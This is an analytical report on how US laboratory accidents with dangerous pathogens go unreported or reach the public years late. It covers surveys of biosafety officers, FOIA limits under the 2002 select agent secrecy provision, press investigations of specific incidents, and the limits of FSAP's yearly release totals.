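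Early reports disagreed on the number of possible exposures. PBS NewsHour's *CDC scientist possibly exposed to Ebola virus* (2014) contrasted a Washington Post report of as many as 12 with CDC's figure of one. The technician completed 21 days of monitoring without falling ill. Processing had destroyed the samples, but CDC tested swabs from the working days before and after the accident and found no live virus. It concluded that the technician had probably never handled any.

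The reforms that CDC made after its summer of accidents may have encouraged staff to speak up, since they had just watched colleagues get into trouble for staying silent. But the BSL-4 laboratory had not yet fully adopted those reforms. CDC now required a signed certificate, stating how staff had killed the virus, for any material that left high containment, and nobody had completed one for this transfer.

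The Ebola accident was also much easier to recognise as reportable. A specific person might have inhaled or touched a deadly virus, which the flow charts covered, and the largest Ebola outbreak on record was under way in West Africa. Another mix-up in which nobody was exposed would have tested the reforms better.

### What biosafety officers think stops people

Single cases can't show how often laboratories leave known accidents unreported. For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim surveyed people who run safety programmes, sending 19 questions in January 2020 to the discussion list of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety. The questions covered how institutions record accidents, who receives the reports, whether respondents knew of unreported exposures to high-risk pathogens, and what might make workers more or less likely to report.

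Sixty-two people replied, but two withdrew their answers, leaving 60. Manheim did not know how many people read the list, so he estimated the response rate at 8.7 per cent by dividing the 62 replies by 712, the number of biosafety professionals who had answered an earlier survey.

Nearly all respondents (97 per cent) said their laboratories required staff to report exposures to at least some pathogens. Most of these reports stayed inside the institution. Of the 41 respondents who oversaw a BSL-3 laboratory, only 14 said reports went to a national agency, and 12 said they went to a state or local one. Of the 19 without a BSL-3 laboratory, only three sent reports to a national or occupational health agency. These figures probably understate how often serious accidents reach an authority, because some respondents seem to have described only routine reports and left out severe incidents that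 are reported separately.

Forty-nine of the 60 agreed that workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety. The same number agreed that workers had significant reasons not to report. The table gives the reasons those 49 chose, and they could choose more than one.

| Reason not to report | Respondents, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 |
| Loss of one's job | 25 |
| Difficulty or complexity of reporting | 25 |
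| Social pressure | 24 |

Manheim took the answers on unreported exposures to high-risk pathogens as evidence that laboratories sometimes delay or omit legally required reports. We can't tell from the survey how often this happens, because an officer who knew of one unreported exposure in a long career and an officer who knew of ten would both have answered yes, and two officers might have had the same event in mind. The reasons in the table are the officers' opinions about other people's motives.

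The sample has problems too. No respondent reported overseeing a BSL-4 laboratory, and Manheim suspected that some had left that question blank because so few such laboratories exist that an answer might have identified them. Sixteen people ticked only one box in each question about motives, possibly because they misunderstood the instructions. Manheim could not tell whether the respondents were unusually candid or had replied because they were proud of their laboratories, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

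CDC itself suspected that some institutions were not reporting accidents. Of 275 institutions registered to hold select agents, 201 reported no theft, loss or release between 2013 and 2015. CDC asked the inspector general of its parent department, HHS, to examine how institutions saw the reporting system. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) gives answers from 21 institutions, which the inspector general picked to cover a range of sizes and types.

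Seven of the 21 institutions had never reported anything, although they had been registered for an average of 12 years. They said that nothing reportable had happened. HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 was underreporting, but it relied on the institutions' own unverified statements and on the absence of federal citations against the seven for failing to report. In early June 2014, the head of CDC's influenza team would also have said, sincerely, that there was nothing to report. The seven may still have had no reportable accidents, because they were smaller and had fewer chances to have one. They averaged three laboratories each, compared with nine at the institutions that had reported something.

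Ten institutions named actual or possible obstacles to reporting. Eight mentioned fear of the consequences, mainly punishment or a damaged reputation, and three said the process was burdensome. One institution said Form 3 groups accidental releases with thefts, so filling it in can feel like admitting to a crime. Another said staff concentrate on dealing with the incident itself. The CDC branch chief did the same on 23 June, and fear played no obvious part.

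Punishment can encourage staff to report accidents or discourage them from doing so. After the influenza accident, CDC's director called for disciplinary action against staff who had knowingly broken protocol or failed to report an incident, Medical Xpress reported. The agency's eventual measures included suspension, reassignment, written reprimands and counselling, according to the article archived by News Sniffer. Nine of Manheim's respondents thought both that legal penalties encouraged workers to report and that fear of losing their jobs deterred them.

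Manheim argued that an institution can penalise silence without punishing those who report. One institution in the inspector general's survey proposed telling staff that their jobs were at risk only if they concealed an incident. This gives a worker good reason to report on the first day, but less reason after a fortnight of silence, because a late report reveals the silence as well as the accident. Such a rule probably needs some leniency for late reports, or workers who delay briefly will never report.

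### Counting the accidents nobody reported

Researchers can measure underreporting more directly by asking workers which accidents they have had and whether they reported them. Studies in Kenya and Brazil suggest that a large minority of laboratory accidents go unreported, though neither study was specific to dangerous pathogens.

*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* covers 116 staff from 108 health facilities in 2014 and 2015. Eighty-nine of them had experienced at least one incident, such as a spill or a cut, and 56 of those (63 per cent) had reported it. Only about a fifth of all the staff worked somewhere with a system for reporting occupational exposures, so many may have had no obvious place to send a report. The odds of reporting were about three times as high for injuries from needles and other sharp objects.

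*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compares accidents recalled by workers at a Brazilian research institute with the institute's formal accident reports. The workers described 29 accidents and the records contained 16, an underreporting rate of 44.8 per cent. The accidents included falls, burns and being headbutted by a horse.

The reporting rate differed greatly by type of accident. Workers recalled six needlesticks, cuts or splashes that clearly involved biological material, and the formal reports also contained six. They recalled 23 accidents of other kinds, while the reports contained ten. None of the five scratches they recalled appeared in the reports. The two groups of six do not match exactly, because the reports contained two contaminated cuts and workers recalled only one. With numbers this small, the equal totals could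 easily be a coincidence.

Still, the pattern agrees with the Kenyan result and with the guess of one of Manheim's respondents that staff reported far fewer than 5 per cent of near misses but perhaps more than 95 per cent of incidents involving the most dangerous pathogens. If people report more when they can see that someone might fall ill, the Brazilian rate probably overstates how many needlesticks go unreported in American BSL-3 laboratories. The same rate could be too low for events like the influenza mix-up, in which a dangerous virus went to the wrong place and nobody was hurt.

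## Accidents reported to regulators but withheld from the public

A laboratory can notice an accident immediately and report it to regulators the same day, yet the public may not learn of it for years. Most of what outsiders know about such accidents comes from journalists and campaigners who requested the files. In the cases they uncovered, the delay before publication ranged from 18 months to about 11 years.

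### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents that a federal agency already holds. The agency searches for the records described, blacks out whatever a legal exemption covers and releases the rest. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to it and then sue. Agencies normally have 20 working days to decide, but large requests often take months or years. Similar state laws cover state universities.

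None of these laws gives a journalist direct access to a private laboratory's files. Washington University in St. Louis is private, but it takes NIH money and has to report certain accidents to NIH, and a journalist can request those reports from NIH. If a company files nothing with any agency, a journalist has nothing to request. In The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident*, Rocco Casagrande of the biosafety firm Gryphon Scientific said a technology billionaire could "do basically whatever the hell they want with any pathogen". His claim is too broad for select agents, but his example was measles, which isn't a select agent.

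Requesters also have to know what to ask for, and often an insider tells them. Alison Young, who reported several of the investigations below, said in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that CDC employees who feared for their careers mailed her tips or left them under park benches. One told her that CDC had sealed the door of a BSL-3 laboratory with duct tape. A year earlier, the airflow there had reversed, blowing air into a clean corridor, and several people had taken antibiotics in case they had inhaled the bacterium that causes Q fever. CDC replaced the door after her articles appeared.

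Requests for information sometimes expose accidents that regulators, like the public, did not know about, as happened at Texas A&M. After a journalist asked the University of Minnesota's biosafety committee for information in 2015, the university discovered four incidents that an employee had failed to report to NIH.

### The 2002 secrecy provision

The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the accident reports that laboratories send to FSAP about select agents. This restriction comes from the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the anthrax letters of the previous year. The disclosure section in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* bars federal agencies from releasing "any notification of a release of a listed agent or toxin" under the Freedom of Information Act, along with notices of theft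 or loss. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page quotes a parallel clause for agents that threaten animals and plants.

Congress made accident notices more secret than inspection reports. An agency can withhold only the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory or the agents it holds, and only after deciding that publishing them would endanger public health or safety. It must refuse all requests for accident notices, even for a report about a pricked finger that contains nothing a thief or terrorist could use.

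The provision has limits, which journalists have used. It binds federal agencies but not universities or state governments, does not restrict the release of summary statistics, and gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. Since the end of 2022, the health secretary has had to tell two congressional committees within 72 hours of receiving a report of a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory, and to name the laboratory. If a select agent escapes from a laboratory's containment area and threatens public health, the secretary must alert the health authorities and, if necessary, the public.

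The ban also applies only to disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. On its face, it doesn't prevent an agency from announcing an accident voluntarily, as CDC did three times in 2014. In early 2015 CDC also announced that it had suspended the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana, where a dangerous soil bacterium had escaped from a BSL-3 laboratory and infected monkeys, but the escape was already in the news by then. CDC said it weighs the public's right to transparency against the risk of helping someone who wants to do harm.

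### USA TODAY in 2014 and 2015

On 17 August 2014, five weeks after CDC announced its influenza mix-up, USA TODAY published *Hundreds of Bioterror Lab Mishaps Cloaked in Secrecy* (Young, 2014). Young used government reports to count more than 1,100 incidents with select agents across the country between 2008 and 2012. More than half led to a medical evaluation or treatment. Investigators confirmed five infections among laboratory workers, all of whom recovered.

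FSAP's reports gave totals and a few vague descriptions, without naming laboratories. The public now knew of over a thousand incidents but could identify hardly any of them, so the publication lag had not ended for nearly all of them.

For its next investigation, in 2015, the USA TODAY Network gathered more than 20,000 pages of internal safety records and incident reports from laboratories, according to *Inside America's secretive biolabs*, the version of the story published by the Virginia television station 13News Now. Reporters identified more than 200 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, which nobody had publicly listed before, and found hundreds of mistakes, violations and near misses. In Georgia, for example, an air hose came off the respirator of an animal caretaker working around a deadly bird flu virus. In Colorado, a worker sent a colleague live bacteria that were supposed to be dead.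 Nobody fell ill in either case.

The reporters also learned that regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories since 2003 for serious safety or security failings. CDC had referred 79 to the inspector general of its parent department, who had fined 19 of them a total of more than $2.4 million. FSAP had suspended five laboratories from all select agent work and expelled two. CDC would not name any of these laboratories, including the two expelled. The Department of Agriculture released a spreadsheet of its own cases but blacked out the laboratories' names, the types of violation and the dates.

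A laboratory can be cited without having had an accident. Regulators fined one "Arizona research university" $165,000 for poor inventory records and inadequate safety procedures. The reporters identified it as Northern Arizona University, whose laboratory director said it had struggled to keep up with changing rules. The figure of 100 laboratories therefore better measures how much enforcement FSAP kept secret than how often pathogens escaped.

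Reporters could sometimes identify a laboratory by combining a vague official description with other public data. FSAP had told Congress about a $425,000 fine against an unnamed laboratory whose lapse in 2008 had infected a cow in a neighbouring herd with *Brucella*. USA TODAY checked which states had reported a case of brucellosis that year. Louisiana, which had been free of the disease since 2000, had reported one, and Louisiana State University ran a *Brucella* research programme.

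The university refused for months to release its records. In November 2014 it told the newspaper that no violation had caused the infection and that nobody had fined it. In December the newspaper obtained federal and state investigation reports showing that the Department of Agriculture had blamed the infection on inadequate safety measures. The department had also cited the university for sending infected research cattle to an unregistered slaughterhouse, which sold the meat for people to eat. Phil Elzer, who had run the research, said federal inspectors had approved that practice at every visit.

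The university was right about the fine. The department had proposed it, then dropped it after an appeal, but never corrected what it told Congress. USA TODAY had itself reported the fine as real in August 2014. When an official account doesn't name the laboratory, neither the laboratory nor anyone else can easily point out a mistake.

The University of Hawaii refused to release records of its safety violations, citing the 2002 act as one reason. The act doesn't bind state universities, and CDC and the Department of Agriculture both said laboratories were free to discuss their regulatory problems. In the papers it filed to defend the refusal, the university accidentally revealed that its Honolulu laboratories were in a federal improvement programme and said it was "proud" of taking part.

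CDC and NIH refused the reporters' interview requests and sent statements instead. CDC called the inspection system adequate, and NIH said that all research carries some risk. Marian Downing, president of the biosafety officers' association, cited the many layers of checks and said she did not think the public needed to be too concerned.

### The government's own laboratories

FSAP also regulates CDC's own laboratories, and for years CDC refused to discuss their enforcement record. USA TODAY won an appeal in what The Washington Times (2016) described as a long fight over a records request. CDC then admitted, on 10 May 2016, that regulators had referred its laboratories for enforcement six times since 2003 and had once suspended a permit.

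CIDRAP's *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016) dates the suspension to about 2007, so the public learned of it roughly nine years late. It covered a lead scientist in Fort Collins, Colorado, and the laboratories working with that scientist on Japanese encephalitis virus, which inflames the brain. Engadget's *CDC labs sanctioned for mishandling potential bioweapons* (2016) reports that the scientists destroyed all their samples after a Department of Agriculture inspection.

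CDC also described the six referrals, and Fox News reported the details. In three cases, CDC staff had failed to kill pathogens before sending them to places not approved to receive them. Two cases involved select agents found in unregistered rooms, and the last concerned inventory and oversight. CDC said none of the violations had endangered the public or made a worker ill. It gave no dates, so readers couldn't tell whether the referrals included CDC's 2006 shipment of live anthrax to Livermore.

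Richard Ebright of Rutgers University told USA Today that there was "no security rationale for withholding the identities of the suspended labs". He was surely right about Fort Collins, because the samples were gone and by 2016 the virus was no longer a select agent. The argument for secrecy would be stronger for a laboratory that still held anthrax and had a faulty lock.

CDC was also slow with accident reports from its own laboratories. USA TODAY waited nearly two years for them and then received redacted copies.

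### 5,500 pages from NIH

NIH, unlike FSAP, releases accident reports on request. The Intercept, an American news site, published a series in 2022 based on more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents covering 2004 to 2021. Its reporters had requested some of the pages, and the rest came from earlier requests by Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, and Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The documents describe hundreds of incidents in research on recombinant material.

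One such accident happened at Washington University in 2016. A graduate student was working alone on a Saturday in a BSL-3 laboratory, injecting a mouse infected with a modified chikungunya virus, which causes fever and can cause long-lasting joint pain. As she withdrew the needle, it grazed her finger through two pairs of gloves. She saw no blood, washed her hands and told nobody.

Four days later she had a fever and chills. The next day spots spread across her skin, and she went to an emergency room, which kept her overnight. A state laboratory found chikungunya in her blood. She told her supervisor about the needle only after falling ill, and the university then reported the infection to NIH. The public learned of it about six years later from The Intercept.

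Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, and an infected person has the most virus in the blood during the first four days. A mosquito species that can carry the virus was abundant in southern Missouri. Scott Weaver, a chikungunya specialist at the University of Texas Medical Branch, thought the student was very unlikely to have started an outbreak, because Americans spend so much time indoors. Any risk to her neighbours had passed by the time even her supervisor found out.

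NIH wrote to the university that it was concerned about the four-day delay in reporting, and asked it to investigate, improve training and consider different needles. The correspondence ended there, although an NIH spokesman said the two sides had resolved the matter. NIH sometimes issues guidance to other laboratories after a notable accident, but did not this time. In 2017, two more researchers at the university pricked themselves while working with mice infected with chikungunya. Susan Cook, the university's biosafety officer, considered these cases successes because both researchers reported the injury immediately and neither became infected.

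The minutes of the biosafety committee's October 2016 meeting do not mention the infection, even though Cook had told NIH that the committee would discuss how to prevent needle injuries. She told The Intercept that most individual injuries were "too granular" for the minutes. Institutions now have to post such minutes online, but a reader who relied on them could miss an infection like this one.

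The NIH files also contain accidents that the 2002 act would otherwise have kept secret. In September 2011, at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in Manhattan, a ferret infected with a recreated 1918 influenza virus bit a researcher through two pairs of gloves. The researcher quarantined at home for a week and did not fall ill. According to The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research*, Mount Sinai reported the bite to NIH and, under the select agent rules, to CDC and the Department of Agriculture. The act bars the release of the select agent report. NIH could release the report made under its own Guidelines, but nobody published the story for 11 years.

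The public's chance of learning about an accident depends heavily on who owns the laboratory and what the experiment involved. If a state university has an accident with a modified select agent, a journalist can ask for the university's file or NIH's. If a private company has an accident with an unmodified select agent, the only report goes to FSAP, which can't release it.

### A respirator hose in Wisconsin

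The University of Wisconsin–Madison has been central to the argument over gain-of-function research since 2011, when Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory there altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets. In November 2013, the university had two accidents with other modified H5N1 viruses. One researcher dropped a plate and splashed virus on his suit, and a week later another researcher pricked his finger with a needle.

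NIH objected to the university's plan to quarantine exposed researchers at home even after high-risk exposures, and threatened to end Kawaoka's grant. The Intercept found no other such threat in the 18 years of files. The university changed its plan, and NIH closed the matter on Christmas Eve. The public learned of the needlestick after 18 months and of the spill only in 2021, according to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022). The government stopped funding this kind of research in 2014 and quietly allowed Kawaoka's experiments to resume about five years later.

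The next accident happened on 9 December 2019. Two experienced researchers were collecting nasal samples from ferrets while a trainee watched. The ferrets had spent about 24 hours with others infected with a modified or ordinary virus, to test whether the virus would spread. The trainee wore a hood that received filtered air from a blower through a hose. During a pause, the trainee noticed that the hose had come off the blower, and someone reconnected it within seconds.

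The researchers radioed out, and the university's responsible official notified FSAP. The trainee followed the quarantine procedure until doctors cleared them. The official and the biosafety officer then decided that there had been no exposure or potential exposure, and that they therefore had no duty to tell NIH's Office of Science Policy, which administers the Guidelines. In its eventual report, the university said they decided this because the ferrets were back in their filtered cages and not yet shedding virus, the staff had disinfected the cabinet and their equipment, and the air left in the hood had already passed through the filter (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2020).

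| Date | Who learned of it | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2019 | The university's responsible official and FSAP | 0 |
| Within days | The NIH institute that funded the work, in conversation | A few |
| 19 December 2019 | The same institute, in writing | 10 |
| January 2020 | NIH's Office of Science Policy, in meetings | 23 to 53 |
| 5 February 2020 | The university's biosafety committee, at its monthly meeting | 58 |
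| 10 February 2020 | NIH's Office of Science Policy, by formal report | 63 |
| 11 April 2023 | The public | 1,219 |

The Office of Science Policy recommended in late January that the university file a report. On the form, the university ticked "Other" rather than "Personnel exposure" or "Loss of containment", and wrote in "equipment failure". According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dec. 9, 2019* page, NIH replied on 27 March that the university's response appeared appropriate, and the exchange ended there.

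Three years later, USA Today published an extract from Young's book *Pandora's Gamble* as an opinion piece. Two weeks afterwards, Wisconsin's Republican members of Congress wrote to the health secretary, the CDC and the NIH, asking for a list of every biosafety incident reported to the health department since 2013 (WisPolitics, *Demand answers on biosafety incident at UW-Madison*, 2023).

The university replied to Young within a day, accusing her in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* (Ackerman, 2023) of leaving out facts it had given her and of portraying a series of meetings with NIH as a delay. Steven Ackerman, the university's vice chancellor for research, added in *Responding to Congressional inquiry related to oversight of research* (2023) that NIH had never said it considered the incident an exposure.

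The dates mostly support Ackerman about the regulators, since FSAP knew immediately and part of NIH knew within days. Whether the trainee had a "potential" exposure is a matter of judgement, and the university's reasons for saying no look sound, though it was judging its own accident. Ackerman's claim that Kawaoka's work was "open and publicly available" is harder to accept. He listed the federal bodies the university had told but cited no public account earlier than Young's. The university posted a redacted copy of its report on a new website only after her article appeared. Under the policy NIH proposed in August 2026, it would probably have had to post the report years earlier.

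### What the files cannot show

The table collects the seven events above for which both ends of the publication lag are roughly known.

| Event | Authority knew | Public could identify it | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a CDC permit, Fort Collins | About 2007 | 2016 | About 9 years |
| Cow infected near Louisiana State University | 2008 | 2015 | About 7 years |
| Ferret bite, Mount Sinai | 2011 | 2022 | About 11 years |
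| H5N1 needlestick, Wisconsin | 2013 | 2015 | 18 months |
| H5N1 spill, Wisconsin | 2013 | 2021 | 7 to 8 years |
| Chikungunya infection, Washington University | 2016 | 2022 | About 6 years |
| Respirator hose, Wisconsin | 2019 | 2023 | 3 years 4 months |

The median lag in this list, about seven years, is not a reliable estimate of the typical lag, because the table can include only accidents that became public. Many others are still in regulators' files, and most of those will probably never have a public account of their own. The sample also leaves out accidents that surfaced quickly because someone died. A University of Chicago scientist died of a laboratory plague infection in 2009, and a San Francisco researcher died of a meningococcal infection in 2012. 13News Now noted that deaths like these tend to reach journals or the national news.

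Redaction varies widely. The 2020 Wisconsin report lacks names and telephone numbers, but a reader can still follow everything that happened. The Department of Agriculture's spreadsheet shows little more than that the department took action against someone. Even a complete report has limits, because the institution that had the accident usually wrote it. When a Wisconsin researcher was pricked by a needle in 2020 while handling a mouse with tuberculosis, a biosafety officer gave the root cause as the animal's natural instinct to be uncooperative.

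The files can't provide an accident rate either. NIH received 644 incident reports from 2010 to 2014, but nobody knows how many experiments or hours of work produced them, and the GAO has said that no single agency tracks how many high-containment laboratories there are. A university may have many reports because it is careless, or because it is large and reports honestly. The University of North Carolina reported five escaped mice in a year, one of them infected with SARS, and its biosafety specialist blamed the complexity of the research rather than poor training. An outsider can't check that explanation without knowing how many mice the university handled.

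NIH described the reported incidents as mainly minor spills, splashes, cuts and equipment failures, and the five confirmed infections in USA TODAY's first count amount to fewer than one in 200 incidents. News stories lead with the worst cases, so someone who has read only about the chikungunya infection and the ferret bite will have too grim a picture of the other 5,500 pages.

Stuart Newman, a cell biologist on the biosafety committee of New York Medical College, thought it reasonable that laboratories don't announce each accident in the local newspaper. But he said that because they handle everything quietly, the public has no idea how often accidents happen, or even that they happen.

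### Montana in 2025 and 2026

The newest disclosures concern Rocky Mountain Laboratories, an NIH site in Hamilton, Montana, with BSL-4 facilities. An employee there may have been exposed to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in November 2025, when protective equipment failed. NIH confirmed the event and said that monitoring had shown no exposure. These details come from tdefender's newsletter article *Experts Warn Lab Leaks ‘Surprisingly Common’*, which also cites documents from White Coat Waste, a group that campaigns against animal experiments. According to those documents, NIH received a report of the incident only in February 2026. This date is odd because NIH runs the laboratory, but it may refer to when a particular NIH office received the report.

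Another newsletter, Disinformation Chronicle, published leaked notes in *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana* about a monkey that bit a worker at the site in November. Seven months later, according to the notes, managers had still not decided where to send staff after such an exposure. The bite may be the same event, although the two accounts describe it differently.

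*The RML Files*, a self-published and openly hostile series by Haslam, describes Montana incident reports from 2011 to 2020 that media outlets requested in late 2020. Haslam claims that they include a 2015 case in which an Ebola researcher's needle went through three gloves. Without independent confirmation, his account is weak evidence of what happened.

The possible exposure in November 2025 is better established because NIH confirmed it. It became public in less than a year, much faster than any accident in the table, but the details came from a campaign group and a newsletter.

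## Accidents published only as yearly totals

The public learned the place and month of the possible exposure in Montana, but it never learns these details about most accidents with select agents. FSAP adds up each year's reports of theft, loss and release and publishes only the totals, without giving the laboratory, date or circumstances of any event. California plans to publish AI incidents in a similar aggregate form.

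The 2002 secrecy provision allows yearly totals, but publishing a total does not end the publication lag for the accidents it counts. The Federal Select Agent Program ran for 13 years before it began publishing an annual report. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) announced the first one on 30 June 2016 and stated that its aim was to improve public understanding of the laboratories in the programme.

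### What the 273 releases were

According to its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received nine reports of loss, 273 of release and none of theft. Registered laboratories, which keep select agents on purpose, filed only 83 of the release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, mostly places such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a sample they were asked to test. Someone who knows only the total might think that pathogens escaped from research laboratories 273 times.

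Suppose a hospital technician cultures a feverish patient's blood on an open bench, as usual, and two days later the bacteria turn out to be *Brucella*. Everyone who worked near the bench may have inhaled them, so the hospital must report a release, even though nobody there was doing research and the bacteria came from the patient.

FSAP and the laboratories agreed that 42 of the 273 releases carried little or no risk of exposing anyone. The other 231 involved occupational exposure, and laboratories gave 945 people health services ranging from symptom monitoring to blood tests and antibiotics. FSAP recorded no illnesses from the releases.

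| Who reported | Releases | Releases with occupational exposure | People given health services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered laboratories | 83 | 41 | 69 |
| Unregistered laboratories | 190 | 190 | 876 |
| Total | 273 | 231 | 945 |

FSAP does not publish the split in the third column, but readers can infer it from its other figures. FSAP attributes the 945 people to 41 registered and 190 unregistered institutions, which add up to 231, the number of releases with exposure. Subtracting 41 from the 83 reports by registered laboratories leaves 42, the number of low-risk releases, so registered laboratories seem to have filed all the low-risk reports. However, FSAP also states that seven of the 231 exposures required no health services, so the 945 people should come from 224 releases, not 231. FSAP probably made a small error, which an outsider can't correct without the underlying reports.

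Research laboratories and other registered institutions accounted for about 30 per cent of the releases, 18 per cent of the releases with exposure and 7 per cent of the people treated or monitored. The total of 273 is therefore a poor measure of danger in research laboratories. It better reflects how often hospital staff handle a dangerous microbe before they know what it is. Those exposures can be serious, because a technician at an open bench has less protection than a researcher in a BSL-3 room.

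The annual report also allows a crude rate for registered laboratories. At the end of 2024, FSAP had approved 8,902 people for access to select agents. The 69 people given health services equal about one for every 130 approved. Some approved people may rarely enter a laboratory, and some of the 69 may not have been on the approved list. A rate per hour of work would be better, but FSAP doesn't publish hours.

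The nine losses look even less alarming on inspection. According to a summary by the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), one laboratory recovered its material and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors. Typically, someone had used or destroyed the material without updating the inventory. FSAP is probably right, but this is difficult to prove. If a vial is missing and there is no record of its destruction, the inventory looks the same whether someone destroyed it or took it home.

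### Details that FSAP could publish

FSAP's annual report for 2024 is much more precise about some other subjects than about releases. Its tables show how often laboratories identified each agent in samples, down to single cases. Laboratories found Nipah virus in one human specimen and Lassa fever virus in another. The report does not break down releases by agent, containment level or cause. It lists six examples of causes, including animal bites, spills and needlesticks, but does not give the number of releases from each.

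Federal officials have counted causes before. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that uses records requests to obtain government documents, described a chart with these figures:

| Cause of release | Reports |
|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or other protective equipment | 138 |
| Failure of personal protective equipment | 22 |
| Needlesticks or other exposures | 10 |
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 9 |
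| Spills | 9 |
| Escaped animals | 4 |
| Bite or scratch from an infected animal | 1 |

The figures add up to 193, which is FSAP's total for releases in 2018, so the chart almost certainly covers that year. It is far more useful than the total alone. Biosafety officers and the public could see from it that needlesticks were a small share of the releases and that four infected or potentially infected animals had got loose, but nobody could use it to identify a particular laboratory.

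Some breakdowns could reveal which institution had an accident, which is a reasonable argument against publishing every one. Only eight registered institutions had BSL-4 laboratories in 2024, and five of them were federal. If FSAP reported one BSL-4 release at an academic institution, readers could narrow the source to two institutions. The argument is much weaker for BSL-3, because FSAP had approved 181 institutions at that level.

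Even a detailed breakdown would count each accident once, whatever its size. CDC's 2014 anthrax accident, after which it recommended antibiotics for 81 people, would probably add one to a yearly total, as would a glove torn near an infected mouse. The number of people given health services helps a little, but 945 people across more than 200 releases could mean about four people per release, or many people in a few releases and very few in the rest.

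The zeros are easier to interpret. If FSAP received no reports of theft in 2024, a rumour that a particular university reported one must be wrong. Similarly, the zero for illness means that no illness was reported from any of the reported releases. But it still depends on laboratories noticing an infection and connecting it with their work, which the Boston University researchers took months to do.

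The Federal Select Agent Program (2024) wrote in its announcement of the 2023 figures that "none of the small number of reported incidents" had created a significant risk to public health or agriculture. APHIS, the Department of Agriculture agency that runs the programme with CDC, used the same words for 2024. Neither announcement defined a small number or a significant risk.

### Have accidents become more common?

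The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that federal law requires a yearly report to Congress on the "number and nature" of the theft, loss and release reports. These yearly reports, the public reports and Young's count for USA Today together cover the period back to the start of the programme. The table gives five points in the series.

| Period | Losses | Releases | All reports, per year |
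|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | – | – | About 21 |
| 2008–2012 | – | – | About 220 |
| 2018 | 8 | 193 | 201 |
| 2019 | 13 | 219 | 232 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 282 |

The first row averages 83 reports over four years, and the second averages Young's count of more than 1,100 incidents over five years. The Judicial Watch records supply the 2019 figures. The 2018 total leaves out thefts.

The yearly average rose about tenfold between the first two rows. Much of the increase probably came from laboratories reporting accidents that they would once have kept to themselves, since the work is unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in a few years. The unreported accidents at Texas universities came to light in 2007, between the two periods, which gave laboratory directors across the country a reason to check the rules. Young may also have counted some events differently from the reports to Congress.

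Releases rose by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2024. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, so it can't explain the rise. Diagnostic laboratories may explain much of it. Work outside a safety cabinet, the usual problem when a hospital unknowingly grows a select agent, caused 72 per cent of releases in 2018. Unregistered laboratories reported 70 per cent of releases in 2024. The two categories are not the same, but they suggest that hospitals and similar laboratories accounted for most releases in both years.

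If so, the remaining reports rose from 55 to 83. Research laboratories may have become less safe, or they may have become more willing to report harmless events, which a safety officer would want. About half of the 83 were the low-risk reports, so the second explanation is plausible if there were only a handful of these in 2018. To decide between the two, a reader would need the number of low-risk reports for each year, split by type of laboratory.

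The 2025 total will be even harder to compare with earlier ones. On 16 January 2025, FSAP removed five agents from its list, including three species of *Brucella* (the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024)). Of the 1,391 identifications that laboratories reported to CDC in 2024, 240 were of those three species, mostly in human specimens. Hospitals no longer have to tell FSAP when such a sample exposes their staff. The number of reported releases will therefore probably fall in 2025, even if as many technicians inhale *Brucella* as before.

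CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), which proposed changes to the select agent list, summarises a comment warning that hospitals would stop reporting *Brucella* exposures if the bacteria came off the list. The commenter said *Brucella* was the laboratory-acquired infection that clinical laboratories most often reported to public health laboratories. CDC replied that brucellosis kills few people and rarely spreads between them, and that doctors readily recognise and treat it.

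That is a fair case for lighter regulation, and more than 280 other commenters wanted at least one of the species removed, mainly to make livestock vaccine research easier. But CDC did not deny that reports would stop, and FSAP's total today would not include an infection like the Texas A&M researcher's. CDC's point about recognition is also doubtful, because that researcher waited about two months for a diagnosis.

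The 2024 proposal could also raise the total, because it would define a release to include any failure of protective equipment in the presence of a select agent, whether or not anyone was exposed. An incident like the loose respirator hose in Wisconsin could then count regardless of whether the trainee might have inhaled anything. These definitions are still pending. The final rule of December 2024 changed the select agent list and left the other proposals to a separate action, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*.

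### Eight to twenty months to become a number

FSAP released its annual report for 2024 on 10 September 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page. An accident on 1 January 2024 therefore appeared in the published total 618 days later (about 20 months), and one on 31 December appeared 253 days later (about 8 months).

This was slightly faster than usual. Nine of the ten reports came out between 6 and 11 months after the end of the year they covered, with a median of about nine months. CDC gives a release date of 21 January 2019 for the other report, which covered 2018. That date is probably a typing error, because it is only three weeks after the year ended and six weeks after the report on 2017 came out.

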